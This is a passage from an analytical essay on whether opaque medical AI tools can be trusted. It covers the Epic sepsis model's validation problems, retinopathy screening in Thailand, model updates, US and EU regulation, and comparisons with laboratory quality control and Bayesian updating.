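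University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives an explanation from Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers. Epic had used billing records to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out scores from after a clinician had acted.

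Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, only that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. So Epic's record may have been correct, but for a different question from the one hospitals were asking. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the model's first version gave figures from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%.

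The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, so the complexity of neural networks does not explain this failure. Logistic regression is normally readable, but people outside the company could not examine this model because it was proprietary. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that its use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed to its poor results. Anyone who could read the list of inputs might have objected that a physician who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, but a test was needed to find out how badly the model performed.

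Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to follow than the first, but hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The table shows how often it scored a patient with sepsis above one without, and the cutoff score, from 0 to 100, at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

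| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Pairs ranked correctly | Score that catches 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But if Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model works better on people who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it during a long, complicated stay, who are more common at the big referral centres in Michigan and Oregon. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers left out the 30% of Michigan's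 sepsis cases that this affected.

Even these labels depend on what physicians do. The researchers counted an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a physician to place those orders can therefore help to get itself counted as correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a case. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the sepsis rate did not change when the hospitals introduced the new model, which is somewhat reassuring, although the hospitals had already been receiving alerts from the old one. They did not measure whether the new model saves lives.

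By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Retinopathy screening in Thailand

The Epic model scored patients less accurately than its record suggested. Google's tool for diabetic retinopathy had a different problem in Thailand, where it gave no result for many patients' photographs.

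Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, and photographs can reveal it early enough to treat. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, Google researchers reported in 2016 that a neural network trained on more than 128,000 photographs detected cases needing referral with a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity above 93%. Thailand seemed a good place to use the network. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that the country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 eye specialists, half of them in Bangkok.

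Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited the clinics over eight months in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

The system accepted only high-quality photographs, to protect its accuracy. Clinics took many of their photographs in poorly lit rooms, and *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' photographs. Staff asked the affected patients to come back another day. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, the researchers worried about the time, cost and travel these problems could impose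 on patients.

A record that covers only accepted photographs leaves out the patients whose photographs were rejected. If a tool detects 96% of cases in the photographs it accepts but rejects a fifth of all photographs, and disease is equally common in both groups, it finds only about 77% of cases on the day. Explaining each result would not have helped, because the problems came from the lighting and the internet. Testing the system in one of these clinics beforehand would probably have revealed both.

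Later evidence is more favourable. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on a prospective study of retinopathy screening, reports that the software and human readers had almost identical results on one measure of accuracy. According to the commentary, the more important questions are still open, such as whether getting a result on the spot makes patients more likely to see a specialist. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes Google's system as now expanding in low- and middle-income countries.

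*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, from 2025, describes the largest example, a Google system that has screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Its training data included photographs from Indian hospitals. Even after so many patients, the researchers thought it necessary to check the system again, because changes in how staff take photographs, in camera calibration or in the patients could have affected its performance. Laboratories routinely run control samples for similar reasons. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* notes that most earlier systems did significantly worse on pictures from handheld cameras, which field workers can carry to remote areas.

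### Do trials of models transfer less well than trials of drugs?

London would respond to such failures with better testing, including prospective trials. A *Lancet* article quoted in Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) takes a similar view, using acetaminophen (paracetamol) as its example instead of lithium. It calls for rigorous validation of AI in as many different populations as possible, rather than explanations for individual outputs.

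Grote objects that the comparison between medical AI and drugs fails after the trial. If a drug trial included the relevant kinds of patients, physicians can often expect a similar effect in ordinary care. But a model that did well in a trial may do badly at another hospital in the same city. This is probably because a drug acts on the body, which works in much the same way in both hospitals, while a model depends on each hospital's cameras, software and record-keeping habits.

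A trial of medical AI also tests the physicians who use it. Genin and Grote discuss seven randomised trials, most of which involved between four and eight clinicians. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior physicians, and assigns three at random to use the AI. The chance that all the seniors land in the same group is one in ten, and their experience could then be mistaken for an effect of the AI or hide a real one. Genin and Grote recommend randomising each pairing of physician and patient instead, so that researchers can compare each physician's results with and without the AI.

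Physicians may also concentrate harder because they feel they are competing with a new machine, and then relax or come to rely on it once it is familiar. One colonoscopy trial tried to deal with this by giving the comparison group a sham system, which drew attention to bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote think this exaggerated the AI's benefit, because the researchers had deliberately distracted the physicians in the comparison group. They recommend longer trials, so that the novelty wears off.

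Drug trials have some of these problems too. Grote acknowledges that philosophers dispute how well trial results transfer, and London stresses that physicians constantly treat people who are older or sicker than the trial participants. The difference between drugs and AI models is therefore one of degree, but it still matters in practice. A hospital does not normally repeat a drug trial before prescribing the drug, whereas the four-site Epic study gives it a good reason to test a model on its own patients.

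Blackman and Veerapen accept that models can fail to transfer but deny that this is an argument for explainability. They say poor transfer reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data, which people can judge if developers are open about how they built the model. A physician can compare a patient's age or ethnicity with those of the people in the training data, as with a drug trial. Blackman and Veerapen add that a model can give a sensible-looking explanation and still be wrong about new patients.

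Disclosure helps most with differences that people already suspect. From a table of patients' ages, a hospital could tell that it shouldn't use a model trained on adults for children, but not that a network was using the position of patients' shoulders. A local test could expose that fault even if nobody understood the network. Toma and Yusupov also suggest using a second program, which wouldn't require interpretability either, to warn the physician when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data.

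Local testing also has limits. If a small hospital sees 50 sepsis patients in a year and the model catches 30 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. The hospital also needs accurate labels for which patients had sepsis. A definition based on billing would mislead it, as it misled users of the first Epic model.

Grote thinks understanding a model can help developers find incidental features before it reaches a new hospital. Larger and more varied training sets would also help, but privacy rules make medical data hard to share, and there are too many possible incidental features to remove them all. Yet Grote also says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new patients. Blackman and Veerapen therefore seem right that hospitals can deal with the transfer problem without interpretability, provided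 developers disclose their data and someone tests the model locally. Interpretability is more valuable where a hospital has too few patients for a useful test.

### When the tool itself changes

Developers often respond to dataset shift by retraining a model on newer data. The retrained model may be better, but the track record comes from the earlier version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* points out that adding data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst.

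The paper introduces the term "update opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a model cannot explain why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. A physician might see two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses from the model. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better.

One way to measure the disruption is a compatibility score:

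compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right about 90 patients in 100, the new one is right about 92, and both are right about the same 84. The compatibility score is 84 ÷ 90, or 93%. Accuracy has improved, but six patients whom the old version would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong result. Physicians who had learned when to rely on the old version may accept those errors. In research that the paper cites, people working with an AI did worse after an update until they adjusted to the new version.

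Versions can also differ between hospitals. The four health systems in the 2026 Epic study each adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study in effect tested four related models. Local adjustment is a sensible response to dataset shift, but it makes one hospital's results less informative about another's.

Frequent updates leave little time to build a record. If a hospital sees 25 relevant patients a month and receives a new version every month, the best local record any version can have is 25 correct results out of 25. By the earlier formula, a version with that record could still have an error rate as high as 11%.

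One objection is that physicians change their minds too, and that committees revise medical guidelines without every physician knowing why. The paper responds that a physician can answer questions about a change of advice, that small updates can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, and that a single model may influence millions of decisions. The first point is less persuasive for guidelines, since most physicians never speak to the committee.

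Developers could provide explanations that compare two versions of a model, but these would be approximations, like other post hoc explanations. They could also publish a summary of what each update changed, though this may be too general to help with a particular patient. More simply, hospitals can run the new version on stored cases before they switch, and look at the patients for whom the two versions disagree. They don't need to understand how either version works, but the cases have to be recent, and the developer must not have used them for retraining. This also tests only the model, not physicians working with it.

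### What evidence do authorised devices have?

A medical AI device can be authorised without the kind of trial London wants. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues. Only 22, or 4%, had been through a randomised trial. Researchers had tested 148 prospectively and 144 retrospectively, on stored data. That leaves 207 devices, about 40%, in none of these groups, or more if the groups overlap.

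Hekler and Buettner still relied on this count in May 2026. They also report that about 97% of AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This route emphasizes similarity more than proof that the device benefits patients.

Some devices have stronger evidence. LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic retinopathy without a physician reading the image, was authorized in 2018 through a different route, for new types of device. In its main trial of 900 people at 10 primary-care sites, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. These figures are lower than those Google reported in 2016, but they come from a prospective trial in the kind of clinic where people would use the device.

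Randomised trials can overturn earlier results. Genin and Grote describe an AI system for diagnosing childhood cataracts that appeared to outperform physicians in a retrospective study but was less accurate than senior consultants in a later randomised trial. Existing trials are also narrow. A review that Hekler and Buettner cite found that most took place at a single centre and that many gave little information about who the patients were.

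The Epic sepsis model is not among the 521 devices. Hekler and Buettner list it as exempt decision-support software, which hospitals can use without FDA review. This classification is odd because they also describe the model as a black box, and clinicians are meant to be able to review the basis of exempt software's advice. A hospital's own test may be the only independent check on such a tool before physicians start using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without an independent check.

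## How far is an AI output like a laboratory test?

Few physicians who order a blood test could explain how the instrument works, and nobody thinks they should ignore the result for that reason. Defenders of opaque AI ask why a validated AI output should count for less. One difference is that hospital laboratories check each new instrument before physicians receive results from it, and keep checking it for as long as they use it, while hospitals often install AI tools without testing them locally.

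In Undark's 2019 article *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist who helped build a model that predicts breast cancer risk, calls the black box problem "a myth". Barzilay says part of the myth is that doctors must understand how a system reaches its decision before they can use it. They already use many technologies they don't understand, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The Harvard physician Isaac Kohane says in the same article that much of the rest of medicine is a black box too. Kohane worries more that nobody knows how often the new programs are wrong, or how that changes over time.

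Physicians may act on a laboratory test result without knowing how the test works if other people have shown that the test is accurate and continue to check it. In its strongest form, the argument is that physicians may therefore also act on the output of an opaque AI tool that people have validated as carefully and check as often. This comparison is closer than the one with lithium, because a blood test and an AI tool both provide information, whereas a drug changes the body.

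Some clinicians already think about AI this way. *The black box and the physician* (Desmoulin, 2024) drew on interviews with 15 professionals in French cancer care and on forms in which neurologists evaluated a prototype for multiple sclerosis. The participants cared far more about training data and validation than about an algorithm's inner logic. But the interviewees were all involved in developing medical AI, so other clinicians may see it differently.

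### From blood sample to potassium result

Suppose a laboratory reports that a patient's potassium is 6.1 millimoles per litre, high enough to threaten the heart's rhythm. The quantity the test is supposed to measure, called the measurand, is the concentration of potassium in the liquid part of the blood. That concentration exists whether or not anyone measures it, and several methods can measure it.

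Most analysers use an electrode with a membrane that binds potassium much more readily than other charged particles. The voltage rises with the concentration, c, roughly as follows:

E = E₀ + S × log₁₀(c)

E₀ is a constant for the particular electrode and S is the slope. The laboratory finds both by calibrating the analyser with two solutions of known concentration, say 3.0 and 7.0 mmol/L. If the readings differ by 22.6 millivolts, the slope is 61.5. If the patient's sample then reads 19.0 millivolts above the weaker solution, its concentration is 3.0 × 10^(19.0 ÷ 61.5), or 6.1 mmol/L.

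The laboratory can also check the slope against the value predicted by physical chemistry, about 61.5 millivolts at body temperature. A much lower slope is a sign that the electrode is wearing out, even if no patient's result looks odd yet.

The calibration is only as accurate as the two solutions, so their manufacturer compares them, directly or through intermediate steps, with a reference material. One example is the frozen human serum that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sells with a certified potassium content. This comparison allows hospitals with different analysers to get nearly the same number for the same blood.

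A laboratory report gives a reference interval beside the result, perhaps 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L for potassium. The interval normally covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside it. It shows that a result of 6.1 is unusual, but physicians know from research on how potassium affects heart muscle that 6.1 is dangerous.

Every day, the laboratory also runs control samples whose results it can predict. Suppose earlier measurements of one control averaged 4.00 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under two common rules, staff stop reporting results if one control is more than three standard deviations from the average, or if two in a row are more than two standard deviations away on the same side. When the analyser is working properly, about one control in 370 breaks the first rule. If the calibration drifts upward by 0.10 mmol/L, a pair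 of controls will break one of the rules about 41% of the time. A laboratory that runs one pair a day then has about an 80% chance of detecting the drift within three days.

Finally, an outside body sends the laboratory samples without disclosing their values. US rules for this proficiency testing generally require five samples three times a year. A potassium result counts as correct if it is within 0.3 mmol/L of the target, and the laboratory must get at least four of the five right.

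The result of 6.1 could still be misleading even if all these checks went well. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the liquid around them, and if some burst while a nurse draws the blood, the electrode will accurately measure potassium that was not in the patient's plasma. Because laboratories know that burst cells release potassium, they also measure how much red pigment has leaked from the cells, and ask for a new sample if there is too much.

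### How biotin spoils a blood test

Biotin, a vitamin that people take for their hair and nails, can cause a less obvious error in tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. In one common design, the laboratory adds two kinds of antibody that attach to troponin, one carrying biotin and the other carrying a label that gives off light. Beads coated with streptavidin, a protein that binds biotin very tightly, then capture the biotin and everything attached to it. The analyser washes away the rest and measures the light, which increases with the amount of troponin.

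If a patient takes large doses of biotin, the excess biotin in the blood sample occupies the beads. The troponin and its label then wash away, so the result is falsely low and a physician could miss a heart attack.

In tests for small molecules such as thyroid hormone, the patient's hormone often competes with an added copy for places on the antibodies, so more light means less hormone instead of more. Biotin reduces the light here too, so the result is falsely high. It can also falsely lower the result for thyroid-stimulating hormone, which laboratories measure with the first design. Together, the two errors look like an overactive thyroid.

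Someone who knows these designs can predict both errors before seeing a wrong result. They can also list the other tests at risk and suggest a remedy, such as repeating the test on an analyser that does not use biotin. A good track record would not reveal any of this if few of the patients in it took large doses of biotin. The growing popularity of biotin supplements was a kind of dataset shift for these tests.

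Specialists had known the chemistry of biotin interference for decades, but the FDA issued a public warning only in 2017, after a patient taking biotin had a falsely low troponin result and died. Specialists could predict the error from the mechanism, but not all of the laboratories, manufacturers and physicians who could have prevented it acted on that knowledge.

Knowing the mechanism also helps when one patient's result looks wrong. Some people have antibodies that link the two antibodies used in a test even when the target is absent. Such antibodies have caused false positives on a pregnancy hormone test, leading doctors to give women surgery or chemotherapy for cancers they did not have. A laboratory can check for this by diluting the sample tenfold, since a real hormone reading should fall to a tenth but a false one often does not. It can also test the urine, because the hormone passes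 into urine but the much larger antibodies mostly do not.

A physician who doubts an "increased risk" label from Tempus ECG-AF can record another ECG. If the second label is the same, the physician has nothing like the dilution test to try, because no known theory predicts how the score should change when the result is genuine.

### Who understands the instrument?

The main weakness of the laboratory comparison is that an assay is opaque only to the physician. If a physician doubts a potassium result, the laboratory staff and the manufacturer can together explain each step from the measured voltage to the printed number. The developers of a neural network can describe how they trained it and every calculation it makes, but they may be unable to explain why it gave a recording a particular label.

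Barzilay's MRI example has the same weakness because, as Blackman and Veerapen point out, radiologists understand the physics of the scans. This knowledge helps them recognise, for instance, when a metal implant has distorted the image around it.

The history of the blood test for syphilis makes this difference look less decisive. In the original test, introduced in 1906, August von Wassermann and colleagues mixed patients' blood with an extract of liver from fetuses that had died of syphilis. They believed that antibodies in the blood were reacting to the bacterium in the liver. Other researchers soon found that extracts of healthy organs worked too, because the antibodies were reacting to a fatty substance in normal tissue. Chemists isolated that substance, cardiolipin, in the 1940s. By then physicians had relied on the test for more than thirty years, even though its inventors' explanation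 was wrong. Laboratories still use tests with cardiolipin.

So medicine has not always required that somebody understand a test. But the Wassermann test gave positive results for some people with malaria or lupus, and physicians had no good way to tell which positives were false. Laboratories now follow up a positive cardiolipin test with one that detects antibodies to the bacterium itself. The second test makes the first much safer to use, and would do so even if nobody had discovered cardiolipin. An opaque AI tool could be safe to use for the same reason, provided an independent test exists. If the tool reports that a heart pumps weakly, an ultrasound can confirm it, but no scan today can confirm a prediction that a patient will develop atrial fibrillation within a year.

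### Could outside checks replace understanding?

*Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Clarke, Bunch and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from a professional society for laboratory medicine, proposes that hospitals manage AI much as laboratories manage tests. Hospitals would validate each tool on their own patients and monitor it afterwards, and outside bodies would run something like proficiency testing. Clinicians would need to know a tool's purpose, performance and limits, but not every technical detail. The brief is advocacy from people whose profession would gain a larger role, and it contains no trial of the proposal.

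One reason to take the proposal seriously is that quality control does not depend on knowing how an instrument works. Theranos, a US company that sold finger-prick blood tests, kept its device's design secret. Federal inspectors did not need to know the design to see from the company's own records that the device had often failed its control checks. Those records would have been equally strong evidence against the device if it had contained an opaque neural network.

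The table shows what the laboratory's checks might look like for a tool that predicts atrial fibrillation.

| Laboratory check | Possible check on the AI tool | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration against a reference material | Compare predicted risks with what happened to many patients | The outcomes take a year |
| Daily control sample | Run a stored ECG whose correct score is known | It tests only the software |
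| Limits on drift | Track the share of patients the tool flags | Sicker patients can raise the share too |
| Proficiency samples | Run secret cases from an outside body | They cover only the problems that somebody thought of |

The daily control is the hardest laboratory check to copy. A control sample goes through the same tubing and electrode as the patient's blood, so it can reveal a fault in either. Testing the software with a stored ECG skips attaching the leads and recording the signal. The same version of the software will normally give a stored recording the same score every day, even if the hospital has bought new machines that make every new recording slightly different. To test the whole process, staff would have to connect a heartbeat simulator to the ECG machine.

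Tracking the share of flagged patients covers the whole process, but it is less precise. In the study by Pfeifer and colleagues, the tool flagged 9.7% of patients. A hospital that analysed 500 similar recordings a week would expect about 49 flags, with limits of three standard deviations at about 29 and 68, so a week with 80 flags should prompt an investigation. But the total would not change if a fault made the tool miss ten patients and wrongly flag ten others.

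Clinicians sometimes do an informal version of proficiency testing. According to Anna Goldenberg, a scientist quoted in Undark, they try some cases on a system and see what it does before deciding whether to trust it. An organised programme could use many more cases and include difficult ones. The organisers would have to keep the cases secret, because a developer who trained the model on them could get a perfect score even if the model performed poorly on new patients.

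None of these checks is good at finding an error like the one from biotin. Proficiency samples would have exposed it only if somebody had thought to add biotin. A large enough random sample of real patients would include people who took large doses, but if they made up one patient in 200, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about five. Their errors would hardly change the average accuracy, and nobody who didn't know the mechanism would have much reason to look at supplements.

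Outside checks could therefore substitute for much of the understanding that laboratories have of their tests, particularly in catching drift, faulty updates and tools that never worked. They protect less well against rare errors with an unfamiliar cause. A hospital that runs all of these checks has good reason to treat an opaque tool's output like a test result. Without them, the comparison gives a physician little reason to rely on the tool, because much of the credibility of laboratory results comes from such checks.

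### Which outputs are most like test results?

Some AI tools measure the same thing as a laboratory test. *Rise of the Machines* (Cadamuro, 2021), a review of AI in laboratory medicine, describes models that estimate potassium from an ECG, which is possible because potassium affects the heart's electrical activity. The output has a measurand, blood potassium, so anyone who doubts it can check it with a blood test. Researchers can validate the model against thousands of blood results without understanding how it calculates potassium from the ECG.

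The comparison also shows how far such a model falls short. One of the models that Cadamuro describes had an error of 9%, which at a true level of 6.0 mmol/L would be about 0.5 mmol/L. US proficiency testing allows only 0.3. An ECG also reflects many things besides potassium, such as heart disease and drugs, any of which might distort the model's estimate. Still, an estimate that needs no blood sample could be useful for deciding who should have a proper test.

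Cadamuro also describes how the company AliveCor tried to develop a watch that estimates potassium. Its first model ranked only 63% of pairs of patients correctly. The researchers had trained it on outpatients, whose potassium varied little and whose blood tests were often taken long before or after their ECGs. When they added hospital patients and used the whole ECG instead of one part of it, the figure rose to 86%. The developers could understand these problems because the output had a definite meaning. They knew that potassium changes from hour to hour, so a blood test taken at a different time from the ECG was a poor label.

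A risk estimate is less like a potassium result because it doesn't measure any quantity in the individual patient, but the same is true of some laboratory results. One widely used breast cancer test measures the activity of 21 genes and uses a published formula to combine the results into a score for the risk that the cancer will return. In a randomised trial that enrolled more than 10,000 women, most of those with middling scores did about as well without chemotherapy as with it. Physicians rely on the score largely because researchers tested what happens when they act on it. A similar trial could give physicians the same reason to rely on an opaque risk tool, although they can also look up what the gene test measures and how its formula weighs the results.

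An AI diagnosis is more like a pathologist's report on a biopsy than a blood test. The report comes from a laboratory, but it is an expert's opinion about what a slide shows. Often no reference material can settle whether that opinion is right, and pathologists can only compare it with their colleagues' opinions, which may differ. In a hard case, a second pathologist can examine the same slide and discuss its features with the first. A physician who gets "malignant" from an opaque tool can also seek a second opinion, but can't get a dependable answer from the tool about which features it used.

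Treatment recommendations have no close counterpart in laboratory medicine. A laboratory may report a potassium of 6.1 mmol/L and phone the ward because the level is dangerous, but it normally leaves the choice of treatment to the physician and the patient. When a recommendation depends on whether six more months of life are worth the side effects of chemotherapy, no reference material could be used to check it.

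Among AI outputs, free text from a language model is the least like a laboratory test result. Laboratories measure a test's precision by running the same sample repeatedly and calculating how much the results vary. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and someone then has to judge whether the answers agree medically. A slight change in the question can also change the answer. Physicians can ask it about almost anything, so a set of control questions covers only a small part of its use. A model that answers exam questions well may still give poor advice about a patient whose records are incomplete.

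These differences depend more on the task than on the kind of model. If a hospital uses a language model only to copy potassium results from scanned letters into a database, each output has a correct value that a clerk can check. The model is still opaque, but staff could test it every day on letters whose results they already know.

### US rules for laboratories

US law treats laboratories and medical software separately, and AI that interprets laboratory data does not fit neatly into either category. Laboratories need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, traces CLIA to negligent laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s, including some that missed signs of cancer on cervical smears.

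Before a laboratory uses a test it has developed, it must establish the test's accuracy and precision, the range of values it can report, the reference interval, the smallest amount it can detect, and how much other substances interfere with the result. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) wants regulators to add an explicit requirement for clinical validity, meaning evidence that the result is related to the patient's condition. It says laboratories already take responsibility for this.

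The two kinds of evidence are easy to separate for potassium, because a laboratory can show that 6.1 is the right number without studying anyone's heart. They can hardly be separated for an AI risk label, because the only way to check whether "increased risk" is right is to see what happens to patients. Applying the current laboratory rules to AI unchanged would therefore leave out the most important evidence.

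In May 2024, the FDA issued a rule that would have regulated laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself, as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on March 31, 2025. According to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), the court found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, and the agency did not appeal. The FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations that September.

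The Association for Molecular Pathology takes the decision to mean that CLIA alone governs these tests at the federal level. CLP's *FDA withdraws final rule regulating lab developed tests* instead describes a return to "enforcement discretion", the FDA's earlier policy of generally not applying its device rules to them. Under either interpretation, a laboratory can usually introduce its own test without FDA review.

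The laboratory rules are less clear when a software company receives a laboratory's data and sends back an interpretation. In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees laboratory certification, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on whether and how the rules should cover such work. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) explains that the request covers AI that helps interpret tissue slides, as well as "data-only" facilities that never handle a sample. The request created no new duties, and the comment period closed on September 14.

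Also in July, CMS took a firmer position by proposing to move ten billing codes for software analyses off the laboratory fee schedule. It reasoned that these analyses do not require a certified laboratory, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. AABB (2026) urged CMS not to adopt the change, partly because it could shift costs to patients and providers. CMS was therefore asking the public about the boundary between software and laboratory testing while already assuming part of the answer in its payment proposal.

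### When can a professional review the basis?

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support software makes a similar distinction, with potassium as an example. Software that turns an electrode's signal into a potassium level is a medical device. Once the level is in the patient's record, it counts as medical information. Software that uses it to make recommendations may be exempt from regulation, but only if a professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations.

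The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's purpose, the inputs it needs, the data behind it and the results of the studies that validated it. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. A physician would need nearly all of this information to judge a track record, and developers can provide it without making the model interpretable. But the FDA adds that seeing how the logic was applied to the patient will help the professional understand the recommendation, and an opaque model cannot show how its logic was applied. The guidance is not binding, and it does not settle whether a well-documented opaque model would qualify.

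The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also expects people in a hurry to rely more heavily on a machine. For example, it would not enforce its device rules against some software that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the software predicted heart problems within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for still not explaining which decisions count as time-critical. Deciding how to respond to a sepsis warning seems to be one, so it is harder to see how the Epic model could be exempt.

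The laboratory comparison does not support this exemption, which is for software that physicians are supposed to check themselves. Physicians can treat a potassium result of 6.1 within minutes, without reviewing its basis, because other people have already checked the analyser. An opaque tool that physicians are supposed to rely on should likewise be under some form of outside control.

US law allows opaque medical AI. The FDA has cleared opaque products, including Tempus ECG-AF, although Cadamuro claims that an FDA regulation on electronic records rules out black-box systems such as deep learning. A reviewable basis for a tool's output can help its developer avoid FDA regulation, but a developer whose tool lacks one can still seek clearance based on its test results.

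### European law

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on transparency. It classifies AI in most medical devices that need an outside assessment as "high-risk". Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must state how accurate the systems are. These duties did not yet bind medical device manufacturers in late 2026. The act as adopted in 2024 applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and the European Commission has since proposed a later date.

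Desmoulin also mentions the act's "right to explanation", which covers decisions made with systems on a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general, so a patient whose physician used an opaque ECG tool could not count on this right. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of automated decisions, but mainly when no human plays a meaningful part in them.

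The EU has a separate regulation for diagnostic tests that analyse samples from the body. Manufacturers must show that what a test measures is linked to the condition, that the test measures it accurately and that the results are correct for patients. These requirements go further than the US laboratory rules, and they also apply to software that interprets such tests. For an opaque model that combines hundreds of laboratory values, it may be much easier for the manufacturer to show that the results are accurate in patients than to show that the pattern the model has found is linked to the condition.

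France goes further than the EU by requiring the designers of medical AI trained on large amounts of data to make its operation explainable to users. Desmoulin points out that these laws leave unclear what information is required, who should receive it, and what should happen if nobody can provide an explanation.

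## Can physicians combine an AI output with their other findings?

Physicians usually have an estimate based on the patient's symptoms, history and other tests before they see an AI output, just as they do before they see a laboratory result. They then have to decide how much the output should change that estimate. Bayes' theorem gives an exact rule for this. Physicians can apply the rule without knowing how the tool works, but it gives wrong answers if the tool has already used some of their evidence.

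### The update rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% probability of disease corresponds to odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If P(disease | positive) stands for the probability of disease given a positive result, then by Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(positive)

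P(no disease | positive) = P(positive | no disease) × P(no disease) ÷ P(positive)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(positive) and leaves:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. For a positive result it equals sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and for a negative result it equals (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

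Suppose a woman has pain when urinating, and her physician puts the probability of a bacterial urinary tract infection at 30%. An AI tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60% marks her positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, or 2, so the odds double to 0.86, a probability of 46%. If the tool had marked her negative, the ratio would have been 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, and the probability would have fallen to 12.5%.

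Counting patients, as in the clinic and screening example, gives the same answer. Of 1,000 women like her, the tool would mark 520 positive, and 240 of those, or 46%, would have an infection.

The rule also lets a physician apply a track record to a patient whose risk is not average. In the study by Pfeifer and colleagues, Tempus ECG-AF flagged 31% of the patients who went on to develop atrial fibrillation and 8% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. A flag therefore raises the average patient's risk from 6% to 19%. If the physician had already estimated a patient's risk at 12% because of palpitations, a flag would raise it to about 33%. But if the physician's estimate was 12% because the patient was 85, the same calculation would count age twice, since the software also uses age.

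### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the woman with the possible infection also has a positive dipstick, a quick urine test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%. Its likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 1.4. Multiplying her previous odds by 1.4 gives odds of 1.2, so her probability of infection appears to rise from 46% to 55%.

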